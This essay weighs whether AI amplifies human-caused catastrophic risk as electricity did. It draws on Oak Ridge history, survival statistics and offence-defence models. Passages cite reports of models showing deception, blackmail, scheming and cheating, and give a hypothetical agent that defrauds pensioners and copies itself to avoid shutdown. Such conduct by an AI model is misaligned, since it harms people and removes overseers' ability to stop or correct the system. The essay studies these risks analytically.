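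Grace and Young make a broader objection to the argument about human values, in which AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would hate. They note that this argument "applies to anything that empowers humans", so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous among desirable technologies. Universal schooling and cheap energy empower people too. But the argument could still identify a real danger. If every large increase in human power is dangerous, then AI is too, and how dangerous it is depends on how much power it adds.

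The most detailed substitution uses corporations. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from the standard argument about superhuman AI systems that pursue goals of their own. This isn't a force multiplier argument, but the method is the same. Grace rewrites it step by step with corporations in place of AI, noting that a couple of pieces don't carry over:

1. Corporations tend to pursue goals, because doing so is useful.
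2. It is hard to give a corporation goals that fully match human welfare. One that aims only to maximise revenue might do well for a time, then use its influence in ways that blatantly harm society.
3. Corporations can do far more than individuals, so they could take control of the future.
4. Therefore the future will very likely be bad.

Grace thinks this argument identifies real problems with corporations, but people don't generally consider them existentially deadly. One could reply that corporations differ from AI because they consist of people, who can rein them in, and because they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace answers that the original argument then needs to mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

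The objection is that the same reasoning would condemn electricity. "AI is different" is a good reply only if the person making it states the difference as a premise that others can check. Grace still guesses at the end of the essay that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

The investor Marc Andreessen makes a looser version of the point in an essay for his firm, a16z. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm. But he calls this a tautology "in some sense", because people can use any technology for good or bad, starting with fire and rocks.

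That's true, but it leaves out how much harm the worst use could do. People can use both a rock and a sample of smallpox for good or bad, but no sensible government would regulate them in the same way. Andreessen also says that the bad uses of AI people worry about are already crimes, so governments should prevent them when they can and prosecute them when they can't. Prosecution is a reasonable fallback for bank robbery, but it's no use against an attack that kills everyone.

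Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their view as placing AI "in the lineage of electricity, the car, and the internet". In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Cars and social media, for instance, affected society in ways that were hard to foresee from the technology alone.

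One of their reasons is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, and that a long chain of causes connects a new capability to its effects on society. Governments, organisations and individuals can intervene at many points along the chain. The limit argument goes straight from greater capability to greater harm, so it also needs the premise that these interventions will fail.

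This is a good reason to doubt that harm will grow automatically, but it's weaker for some harms than others. A hospital that adopts AI has to satisfy regulators, retrain staff and change its procedures. Somebody who secretly uses AI to design a virus can skip most of those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't claim to know what AI will be like in the distant future. They compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

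A related mistake is to assume that large effects must be lasting ones. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, uses electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel to criticise the popular argument that people should work on AI because it will change the world enormously. All four inventions changed the world, but it's difficult to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development that would have had a lasting and foreseeably good effect. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for people today probably couldn't have done much. Garfinkel thinks the important thing is leverage, which means finding something that could go either way and is likely to stay the way it goes far into the future.

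AI Impacts quotes Ngo's reply that AI may be easier to influence than the industrial revolution was. He guesses that AI will develop faster, so fewer people will hold power during the transition.

Garfinkel's point is about what people should work on, but the limit argument has a similar gap. An amplified harm could be enormous without being permanent, but an existential catastrophe must be permanent. Garfinkel doubts that a war of middling size by historical standards would have much effect on the long-run future. Extinction would have such an effect, so anyone who can show that AI might cause extinction has answered this objection. Garfinkel was also fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance as fields to work in, partly because so few people were working in them at the time.

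### What electricity did for the atomic bomb

Electricity greatly amplified the American effort in the Second World War, so the comparison is less reassuring than it seems to people who think of electricity as fairly harmless. *Powering World War II*, a history by the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplied much of the power, describes Alcoa as one of two especially important customers. Alcoa's plant near Knoxville was then the largest aluminium plant in the world. President Roosevelt had demanded an air force of 50,000 planes, and making the aluminium for them took electricity. The authority rushed to build two more dams largely for this purpose, and finished one of them in 12 months and 17 days.

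The other customer was a secret complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the atomic bomb. The government chose the site partly because the authority could provide enough power and cooling water.

According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010), the Oak Ridge complex was consuming one-seventh of all the electricity produced in the country by the end of the war. The National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*, a roadside sign, gives the same fraction and attributes it to Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer.

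That figure is wrong. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found it improbable and checked it against wartime records. Oak Ridge's consumption peaked in August 1945 at about 200 million kilowatt-hours for the month. The country was generating about 22.7 billion kilowatt-hours a month, so Oak Ridge's share was

200 million / 22,700 million ≈ 0.9%

The official figure is therefore about 16 times too high. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, which was about one-eighth.

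The correction makes Oak Ridge a better warning about general-purpose technologies. Oak Ridge used less than a hundredth of the country's electricity, while the rest went to homes, farms and other factories. Someone who judged electricity by its typical use would have missed the most dangerous thing it made possible. Likewise, nearly everyone uses AI for harmless purposes, but that doesn't show that its worst use will be tolerable.

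But Oak Ridge also shows why multiplication is a poor model of how a technology becomes dangerous. Reed calculates that the main enrichment plant, Y-12, used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours between November 1943 and July 1945, about 100 times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released. The bomb was so destructive because it released this smaller amount of energy almost instantly over a city, whereas Y-12 used its electricity over 21 months.

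What electricity could do also depended on what people knew. In 1900, no amount of electricity could have produced an atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered nuclear fission. Even in 1945, building one took much more than electricity. According to the Department of Energy's history, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the magnets at one plant. The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion. So electricity helped one government do far more damage without putting the bomb within reach of everyone who had electricity.

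After the war, the weapons programme took a much larger share of US electricity. By 1957, according to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, the Atomic Energy Commission was using 6.7% of it.

### Accepting the conclusion about electricity

Supporters of the limit argument can point to this history and accept the supposedly absurd conclusion that industrial technology, including electricity, created existential risk. A proves-too-much objection works only if the parallel conclusion is implausible, and people who lived through the Cold War might not find this one implausible.

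Nielsen says something similar about quantum mechanics. It helped produce modern materials, much of molecular biology and the semiconductors in every computer, but it also helped produce nuclear weapons. He thinks people couldn't have had the benefits without the danger. He notes that the view that humanity should therefore have avoided quantum mechanics is far from universal.

This reply is only as strong as the evidence that industrial weapons could cause an existential catastrophe. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that even launching every nuclear warhead probably wouldn't cause extinction, but civilisation might still not recover. If it would recover, then electricity helped to create a terrible risk through nuclear weapons, but not an existential one.

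Accepting the conclusion doesn't mean condemning electricity, either. Even if electricity created an existential risk, deciding whether people should have done without it would require weighing that risk against all of electricity's benefits, such as keeping vaccines cold and hospitals running. A person could consistently think that electrification slightly increased existential risk and was still well worth it, and could think the same about AI.

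It is also hard to decide how much of the risk to blame on electricity. Enriching uranium at Oak Ridge also required steel, railways and arithmetic, and it would be strange to call arithmetic an existential risk. If every necessary ingredient counts, the claim becomes almost empty. To avoid this, a supporter of the argument would need to estimate how much a technology adds to the danger, given the other tools people have.

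Even if nuclear weapons could end civilisation, the history of electricity supports only the claim that *some* amplified risks become existential. Electricity made the uranium bomb possible because physicists had found a process that releases an enormous amount of energy from a small amount of material. Burglars had no equivalent discovery to use, and a century of electric torches and drills hasn't made burglary a threat to humanity. This is evidence against the claim that amplification can make *any* human-caused risk existential.

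### Whether survival so far is evidence of safety

Critics can also point out that people have gained enormous destructive power and survived. Nielsen imagines a sceptic who asks how people in 5,000 BCE would have viewed a future in which each person could do a thousand times as much damage. They would have seen no way to avoid ruin. But ideas and institutions improved, and people developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

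The thousandfold increase is only illustrative, but the example is a good reply to the claim that more power automatically means proportionally more destruction. As people gain power, they also change their laws, their habits and who has access to the worst weapons. Thousands of nuclear warheads exist today, for instance, but an ordinary office worker can't launch any of them.

Nielsen accepts that better governance "helped a lot", but he thinks it is foolish to assume that governance will keep pace with advanced AI. The people of 5,000 BCE and their descendants had thousands of years to adapt.

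They also spent nearly all that time without any weapon that could have destroyed humanity. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the roughly 7,000 years since then, a little over 1%. Before that, even very bad governance could not have caused people's extinction, so their survival is very weak evidence that good governance prevents it.

The 81 years since 1945 are more relevant, but there aren't many of them. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were *p* every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

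| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

Survival is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1%. A yearly risk of 0.1% would mean nearly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe over a century.

Even this may give survival too much weight, because anyone who examines the historical record will find that humanity survived, however high the risk was. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in human extinction, nobody would be alive to cite it as an example of the danger.

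How confident people should be that the risk is low depends heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose that, before considering the record, someone thinks a yearly risk of 0.1% and a yearly risk of 5% are equally likely. Their confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to about 98% if survival is ordinary evidence, but stay at 50% if survival is worthless as evidence because they couldn't have observed anything else.

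Philosophers disagree about which of these is right. In a well-known example, a firing squad of 50 marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed the alternative, but could still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. This suggests that survivors can treat their survival as evidence. But if an enormous number of prisoners each faced a squad that was really trying to kill them, a few would survive by luck, and if they all reasoned as the first prisoner did, they would all be wrong. So it seems too strong to say that survival is worthless as evidence, but also risky to treat it like any other observation.

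The survivor problem is much smaller for disasters that leave many people alive. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would have left billions to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is real evidence that one is unlikely in a given year, though the record is short. Critics of the limit argument would do better to cite this than humanity's survival. It is also some evidence against existential catastrophes, at least those that would begin with the kind of war or attack that usually leaves survivors.

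How far this evidence applies to AI depends on what has kept people safe. If it was mainly good laws and sensible leaders, they might continue to do so when AI makes everyone more capable. But if the main protection was that the worst weapons took billions of dollars and thousands of workers to build, then 81 years of survival are weak evidence about a world in which AI has made them cheap.

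## Whether AI differs from electricity in ways that matter

If people have been safe because the worst weapons are expensive, AI might be dangerous in a way that electricity wasn't. A defender of the limit argument can answer the electricity objection this way, by adding a premise that is true of AI but false of electricity. Writers on AI have suggested at least five such premises.

A difference between AI and electricity matters here only if it affects whether an amplified harm could become existential. AI needs computer chips and a light bulb doesn't, for example, but that is no reason to fear AI. One way to test a premise about AI is to apply it to other technologies. If it is also true of the printing press, which never threatened humanity's survival, it can't be enough to make a technology an existential danger. Any premise that is false of nuclear technology isn't necessary for a technology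 to be very dangerous.

A critic might say that people always think the latest technology is different. Canadian parliamentarians put a similar question to Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who warned about earlier general-purpose technologies were wrong, "but some of them were right sometimes". He said that nuclear weapons turned out to be real and catastrophic, and that people treat them very differently from the internet.

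Nuclear weapons are an awkward example of a general-purpose technology because most of the economy has no use for them. But Bourgon's reply depends only on the point that a poor record of past warnings doesn't make the next one false. If one warning in 20 had been right, the reasons behind a new one would still be worth examining. He added that Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who helped to found the field of AI, were already thinking about how to control a system much smarter than people. They could have been mistaken, but their concern didn't come from unfamiliarity with the technology.

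### Destructive projects with few helpers

One of the arguments that AI Impacts lists is about the "differential advancement of unpopular projects":

1. Until now, large projects have needed the labour of many people.
2. This holds back projects that most people won't work on, and it holds back projects that others would work to stop even more.
3. Projects to cause great destruction, such as genocide, belong to both groups.
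4. AI will let large projects go ahead with very few people.
5. Therefore AI will make projects to destroy the world easier, and one of them is more likely to succeed.

AI saves labour for harmless projects too, but a secret plot gains more from this because every human helper might go to the police. If each member of a plot has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody in a group of 100 talks is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%. A hospital that replaced 90 of its 100 staff would save on wages, but its chance of opening wouldn't rise by a similar factor.

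Governments could also do without helpers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) points out that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. A swarm of autonomous armed drones would have no such limits. This matters because a dictatorship has to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, and dictators have often fallen when their soldiers stopped obeying them.

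AI Impacts itself raises the best objection, that the argument describes an effect without establishing how strong it is. History suggests that needing helpers was never a very reliable safeguard. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of recruits, and the organisers of genocides have found many people willing to take part. If a destructive project can find helpers anyway, replacing them with AI makes less difference.

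AI might also not replace people as completely as the argument assumes. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, describe total automation as only one direction AI could take, another being to increase what teams of people can do together. But they also think Silicon Valley's dominant programme is almost entirely about automating human labour. And whatever kind of AI most businesses use, a plotter needs only one system that can do the helpers' work.

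A chatbot can also refuse to help. Amodei writes that Anthropic trains its models never to help with biological weapons and runs a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. A plotter who replaces a reluctant biologist with one of these models may be no better off. However, Amodei also says that people can trick any model into ignoring its training, and not every company has added a second safeguard. So the argument depends partly on whether AI safeguards are more reliable than the consciences of the people AI replaces.

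Electricity did replace some helpers. An electric crane does the lifting of many labourers, but people still have to design the project, run the machinery and solve problems. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point: when machines replaced muscle in the Industrial Revolution, people could move to mental work, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines took over that too. A destructive project that used electricity therefore still needed people to do the thinking, and those people could refuse.

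The printing press replaced copyists but few other workers. The internet makes helpers easier to find but doesn't remove the need for them, though a single hacker can use it to command thousands of hijacked computers. Nuclear technology is a mixed case, because building the first bombs took an enormous workforce but a small crew can launch a finished one.

### Motive without training

Amodei bases a second premise on the idea that mass killing requires both motive and ability. He takes this idea from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, and he expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither.

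Amodei adds that motive and ability may be negatively correlated. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner might want to, but probably couldn't finish the training. A powerful AI could remove that barrier by guiding the loner through each step.

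This makes the spread of dangerous knowledge worse than the earlier example of a deadly virus suggested. There, AI spread the knowledge from 1,000 experts to 100,000 people, and the expected number of attackers rose a hundredfold. That calculation assumed that one person in 10,000 would want to attack, whether or not they were an expert. If only one expert in 100,000 would, the expected number of attackers among the original 1,000 is 0.01. The other 99,000 people, still at one in 10,000, add 9.9, so the total rises almost a thousandfold.

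Some people have had both the skill and the motive. Amodei mentions the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs and avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax letters. He thinks such cases become famous because they are so unusual. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answered that most people are "busy" and don't want to do it.

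The correlation may be weaker than this suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage from the same essay in which Amodei concedes that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated. This helps the sceptic less than it might seem to, because a well-educated person may still know little about virology. Amodei believes that, without safeguards, models are approaching the point where they could help somebody with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, to produce a bioweapon. A terrorist with an engineering degree might therefore gain the most from AI.

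Another objection is that the internet already contains the necessary information. Amodei replies that genomes are freely available, but some key steps and a great deal of practical know-how aren't. He is most concerned about an AI that works with an ordinary person for weeks or months and helps whenever something goes wrong, as technical support does with a broken computer. The person would also need materials, but those may be easier to get than one would hope. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

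Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen raised, is that people who want to kill may not be interested in a bioweapon even if AI can help them make one. A plague might infect the attacker, can't easily be aimed at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The process would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

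Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and some terrorists, such as the hijackers of 11 September 2001, spend a long time preparing. Even a rare motive has to lead to an attack only once. This is a good reason to expect that somebody will try eventually, though he would bet against attacks beginning as soon as they become widely possible. But he is mostly describing an attack that kills millions, which would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

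To reach that threshold, the newly able attacker needs something much worse than a known disease. Amodei raises one possibility, "mirror life". The molecules in living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and organisms built from the opposite forms might be indigestible to everything that normally breaks down living matter. In the worst case, they could spread until they crowded out all other life. In a 2024 report, a group of scientists concluded that people could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Both the creation of such bacteria and their effects are very uncertain, so for now this shows only that the upper limit on biological harm might be very high.

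Electricity did not give people a virologist's skills. The printing press and the internet come closer, since a chemistry textbook or an online video gives technical knowledge to anyone who wants it. But the reader still has to understand the material, practise, and work out why an experiment failed, and people who can do all that have usually had some training. AI differs from these two technologies in degree, possibly a very large one. Nuclear technology is almost the reverse of what the premise describes, because it has stayed with states and trained specialists, and its danger comes from how much damage those few can do.

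### A technology that invents technologies

AI might also discover dangerous technologies long before people would have, which in terms of Bostrom's urn would mean drawing the balls faster. AI Impacts gives molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as foreseeable examples. It also lists the counterargument that many technologies speed up progress, and it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others.

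That counterargument is right about the simple version of the premise. Electricity is a general-purpose technology partly because it prompts further inventions. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the plough and the steam engine as examples of breakthroughs that set off waves of innovation.

The defender needs the narrower premise that AI does the inventing. Electricity made the refrigerator possible, but a person had to think of it. Bourgon told the parliamentarians that a system able to do the type of thinking people do could "automate the process of automation", which he considers a difference in kind. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly claims that every earlier technology complemented human thinking, while AI emulates it.

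The most dramatic case would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one still. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself.

A simple calculation shows both why people take this seriously and where it could fail. Suppose the first successor takes 12 months to build and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Ten generations would take about four and a half years, and the total time for any number of generations, however large, would never exceed

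12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

An unlimited number of generations in five years is impossible, so something has to slow the process down. Suppose six of the first 12 months go to work that better AI can't shorten, such as building data centres and waiting for experiments. Then every generation takes at least six months, and ten take just over seven years. Progress is still fast, but no longer explosive. The calculation also doesn't show how much better each generation is than the last.

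Narayanan (2026) emphasizes such bottlenecks in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers in July. He thinks the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. At one end, an AI tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he compares to methods researchers have used for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who contribute to the field. Even if AI could do that, he argues, most of the obstacles would be outside the laboratory. A new medicine often needs trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of intelligence will make it possible to predict the weather precisely a year ahead.

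Narayanan's view of self-improvement itself seems to have shifted. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the field was "nowhere close" to it, and acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. Ten months later, he described it as achievable in the laboratory but maintained that it wouldn't suddenly transform the economy.

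The evidence on whether AI can do research varies greatly with the kind of research. Narayanan's team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that human researchers have worked on but haven't yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer and the judges know the subject well. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers, according to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). But the article also describes rapid progress on tasks whose success is easy to verify. In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had worked on for years, and *AI is not normal technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry.

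Some destructive inventions are easier to test than others. A program can check within seconds whether a software attack works, so AI may improve quickly at finding such attacks. Checking whether a new virus spreads between people is much slower and more dangerous for whoever does it. But the delays that Narayanan describes in medicine wouldn't all apply to someone making a weapon in secret.

If AI can invent by itself, it differs from all four older technologies. Printed books and the internet helped inventors share ideas, and nuclear physics led to reactors, medical isotopes and the hydrogen bomb, but people did the inventing each time. The premise is also unusual because an inventive AI could increase the maximum damage a harm can do, by finding a more destructive method if one exists.

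### Spreading faster than institutions adapt

People had a long time to adapt to electricity. Narayanan describes how factories once ran on a single large steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first swapped the steam engine for electric power and were disappointed. The large gains came when they sent power to wherever workers needed it and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. That took 40 years and required new training and new labour laws. One argument is that if AI spreads in a few years, there won't be time for the equivalent changes in law, policing and public health.

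Whether AI is spreading that fast is disputed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's transformative effects would take decades. They expect delays at each of three stages: the invention of new methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products. In their latest statement, published in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues say that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in AI's capabilities will.

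Much of the argument in AI as Normal Technology is that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people who have access to a technology don't necessarily adopt it. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before.

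They also criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because the chart stops there. A year later, the number had apparently only doubled.

These figures are old by the standards of AI, but people who study adoption still see a familiar pattern, in which early adopters show others what a tool can do and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk to historians in November, Vinsel (2026) called the pattern so far "totally normal, and boring even". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has an interest in rapid adoption and seemed disappointed. He said the pace felt "sort of surprisingly slow" given what was possible (Fortune, 2026).

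*AI is not normal technology* gives two main replies. The first is that surveys of adults leave out businesses that build AI into their own software and probably miss the heaviest users. The second is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, "not about the thing being adopted". A technology could take 50 years to transform society and still transform it more than electricity did.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, without the gradual introduction that the internet had in the 1990s. People came online as computers became cheaper and more websites appeared, and many had practised at work or at a friend's house before they bought a connection. Narayanan and Kapoor think the sudden arrival of AI capabilities has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster to the people living through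 it.

The force multiplier argument, though, depends on how quickly people who misuse AI adopt it compared with institutions, rather than on the average speed of adoption. A swindler can try a new model on the day it comes out, while a bank has to test it, consult its lawyers and retrain its staff. Slow adoption by institutions widens this gap unless the bank's defences improve in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is therefore reassuring about sudden mass unemployment but much less so about misuse. A small share of users can also be a lot of people, since one per cent of 200 million is two million.

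Attackers won't necessarily adopt AI quickly. They too have habits and need time to learn new technology, and a terrorist group that is used to guns and bombs may stay with them, much as Vinsel's ordinary users stay with tools they know. But a few early adopters among attackers might be enough.

The premise that AI moves too fast for institutions separates it from electricity if we measure how quickly people gain access, but perhaps not if we measure how long society takes to reorganise. The premise does less to separate AI from the printing press, the internet and nuclear weapons. The Vatican issued its first general index of forbidden books in 1559, about a century after Gutenberg printed his Bible. Laws on privacy and online fraud have lagged behind the internet. States didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. It seems common for important technologies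 to move too fast for institutions, and most of them haven't threatened humanity's survival.

### Aims that users don't share

The clearest difference is that AI might act on aims of its own, which electricity cannot do. Amodei reports that AI models have shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating, and says that training a model is more like growing something than building it.

Amodei rejects the view that sufficiently capable AI will inevitably seek power. The usual argument is that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI trained on many tasks will learn to pursue it. Amodei thinks this wrongly assumes that models consistently pursue a single goal, when in practice they pick up a range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. His own worry is more modest. He expects models to develop strange behaviours for many reasons, some of which will be persistent and coherent,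 and some of those could be destructive. For instance, an AI might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they think this doesn't require technical breakthroughs. In his July talk, Narayanan compared the worker of the future to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but decides where the load goes. He thinks a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be dystopian even if the systems did exactly what people intended, so he would rather prevent it through policy than rely on making the systems trustworthy.

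This is a sensible aim, but showing that people can stay in control doesn't show that they will. *AI is not normal technology* gives examples of people already giving AI access, such as by letting it answer their emails or using it in the armed forces. Companies racing each other also have a reason to accept systems that make errors. Narayanan agrees that keeping control will take hard political work, so much of the disagreement is about whether people will do it.

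It isn't always obvious whether an AI has gone beyond its user's aims. In 2023, an anonymous developer set up a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It posted threats on Twitter and did no real damage. ChaosGPT was a force multiplier, because the developer supplied the aim. If a charity asked an AI agent to raise money and the agent did so by defrauding pensioners, the charity would have chosen the goal but would have rejected the method. An agent that copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, for reasons unrelated to fundraising, would have gone even further beyond the charity's aims, and nobody could reasonably call it a multiplier of the charity's efforts.

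A defender who relies on this premise can fully answer the electricity objection, but only by giving up the force multiplier argument, because an AI that seized control for its own reasons would be dangerous even if no terrorist, dictator or swindler had ever used AI.

### Which technologies each premise sets apart

The other premises are still about AI serving people's aims, but none of them supports the claim that AI could make *any* human-caused risk existential. Each describes AI removing something that has limited certain harms, such as the need for helpers, the need for skill, or the slow pace of discovery. Shoplifting doesn't require many helpers or advanced skill, so removing those needs doesn't increase the most harm it can do.

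For a harm like an engineered plague, several of these limits apply at once, so the argument's defender may need more than one premise. An attacker who gains a virologist's skills might still need helpers or an undiscovered pathogen. But each extra premise could be false. If a scenario needs three, and each independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%.

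In the table, "yes" means that the premise, if it is true of AI, separates AI from the technology in that column.

| Premise about AI | Electricity | Printing press | Internet | Nuclear technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces the willing helpers that destructive projects need | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly: many people to build a bomb, few to launch it |
| It gives dangerous skills to people without the training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
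| It prompts further inventions | No | No | No | No |
| It makes inventions itself, including better AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It spreads faster than institutions adapt | Disputed | No | No | No |
| It can act on aims its users don't share | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

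## Whether AI strengthens protection as much as attack

An attacker who no longer needs helpers or training still faces defenders who also have AI. If AI amplifies everything people do, it also amplifies the work of police officers, vaccine researchers and the engineers who repair software. The limit argument includes only the amplification of harm. How much the danger grows depends on which side gains more, and on how attack and defence work for each kind of harm.

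### A simple contest

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability

P = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

where *A* is the strength of the attack and *D* is the strength of the defence. If *A* is 1 and *D* is 99, the attack has a 1% chance. If AI makes both sides ten times as strong, the chance is 10 / (10 + 990), which is still 1%. It would stay at 1% if AI multiplied both by a billion. In this model, then, taking the amplification to the limit adds no risk at all, as long as both sides get the same multiplier.

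If AI multiplies attack by ten and defence by only five, the chance rises to 10 / 505, or about 2%. The risk has doubled even though the defenders are five times as strong as before. So to work out the risk, we need to know how much AI helps defenders as well as how much it helps attackers.

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, also uses *A* and *D*. The chance of extinction rises with the world's dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with its defensive capacity, *D*. Leigh expects markets to favour *A*, because a company keeps much of the profit from building a more powerful technology, while much of the benefit of making the world safer goes to its rivals, other countries and future generations. This is a good reason to doubt that the two multipliers will be equal by default, though Leigh doesn't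 measure how fast *A* or *D* is growing.

Even if AI multiplied protection and attack equally, that might not suffice, because AI can also increase the number of attempts, and for the worst harms one success is enough. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts to the contest between attack and protection, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently.

| What AI does | One attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
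|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or multiplies both sides equally | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Attack × 10, defence × 5 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Attack × 10, defence × 20 | 0.5% | 5% | 40% |

In the last row, defence improves twice as much as attack. But if AI also raises the number of attempts from 10 to 100, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 40%. If each attack became 10 times as strong, defenders would have to become about 100 times as strong to keep that chance at 10%.

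The assumption of independence is often too pessimistic, because some defences work against many attackers at once. A software fix stops everyone who relies on the same flaw, whereas a security guard can protect only one door. Similarly, vaccination works better against ten thousand attackers using the same virus than against ten using different ones.

### When both sides scale up

In the simple contest, only the ratio of attack to defence matters. Many writers on war have assumed something similar, saying for example that an attacker must spend $3 million for every $1 million the defender spends. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this assumes $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. They ask what happens to the offence-defence balance (how easy attack is compared with defence) when both sides invest more.

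In one of their cases, a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where along the border the attack will come, so it spreads its army out, while the attacker concentrates on a few points. When both armies are small, the defensive line is thin everywhere, and growth in both armies lets more attackers break through. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. As the armies keep growing, the defender eventually has enough troops at every point that the attacker can't outnumber them by enough to get through.

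Their second case is the search for software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. If there are *N* flaws in total, and the attacker and defender separately find *A* and *D* of them at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to exploit. Later, the defender has found nearly every flaw, so the attacker has little left to exploit.

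If a ship's interceptors each have a fixed chance of missing an incoming missile, however, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship. To prevent that increase, the defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could build one, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. Swarms of drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate.

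The next table puts invented numbers into their formulas. At the start, each army has five divisions to cover ten points, at most ten divisions fit at one point, and the attacker loses two divisions for each defending division. Each side finds ten of 100 software flaws. The attacker fires ten missiles at a ship defended by 20 interceptors, each of which works 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get through hit the ship.

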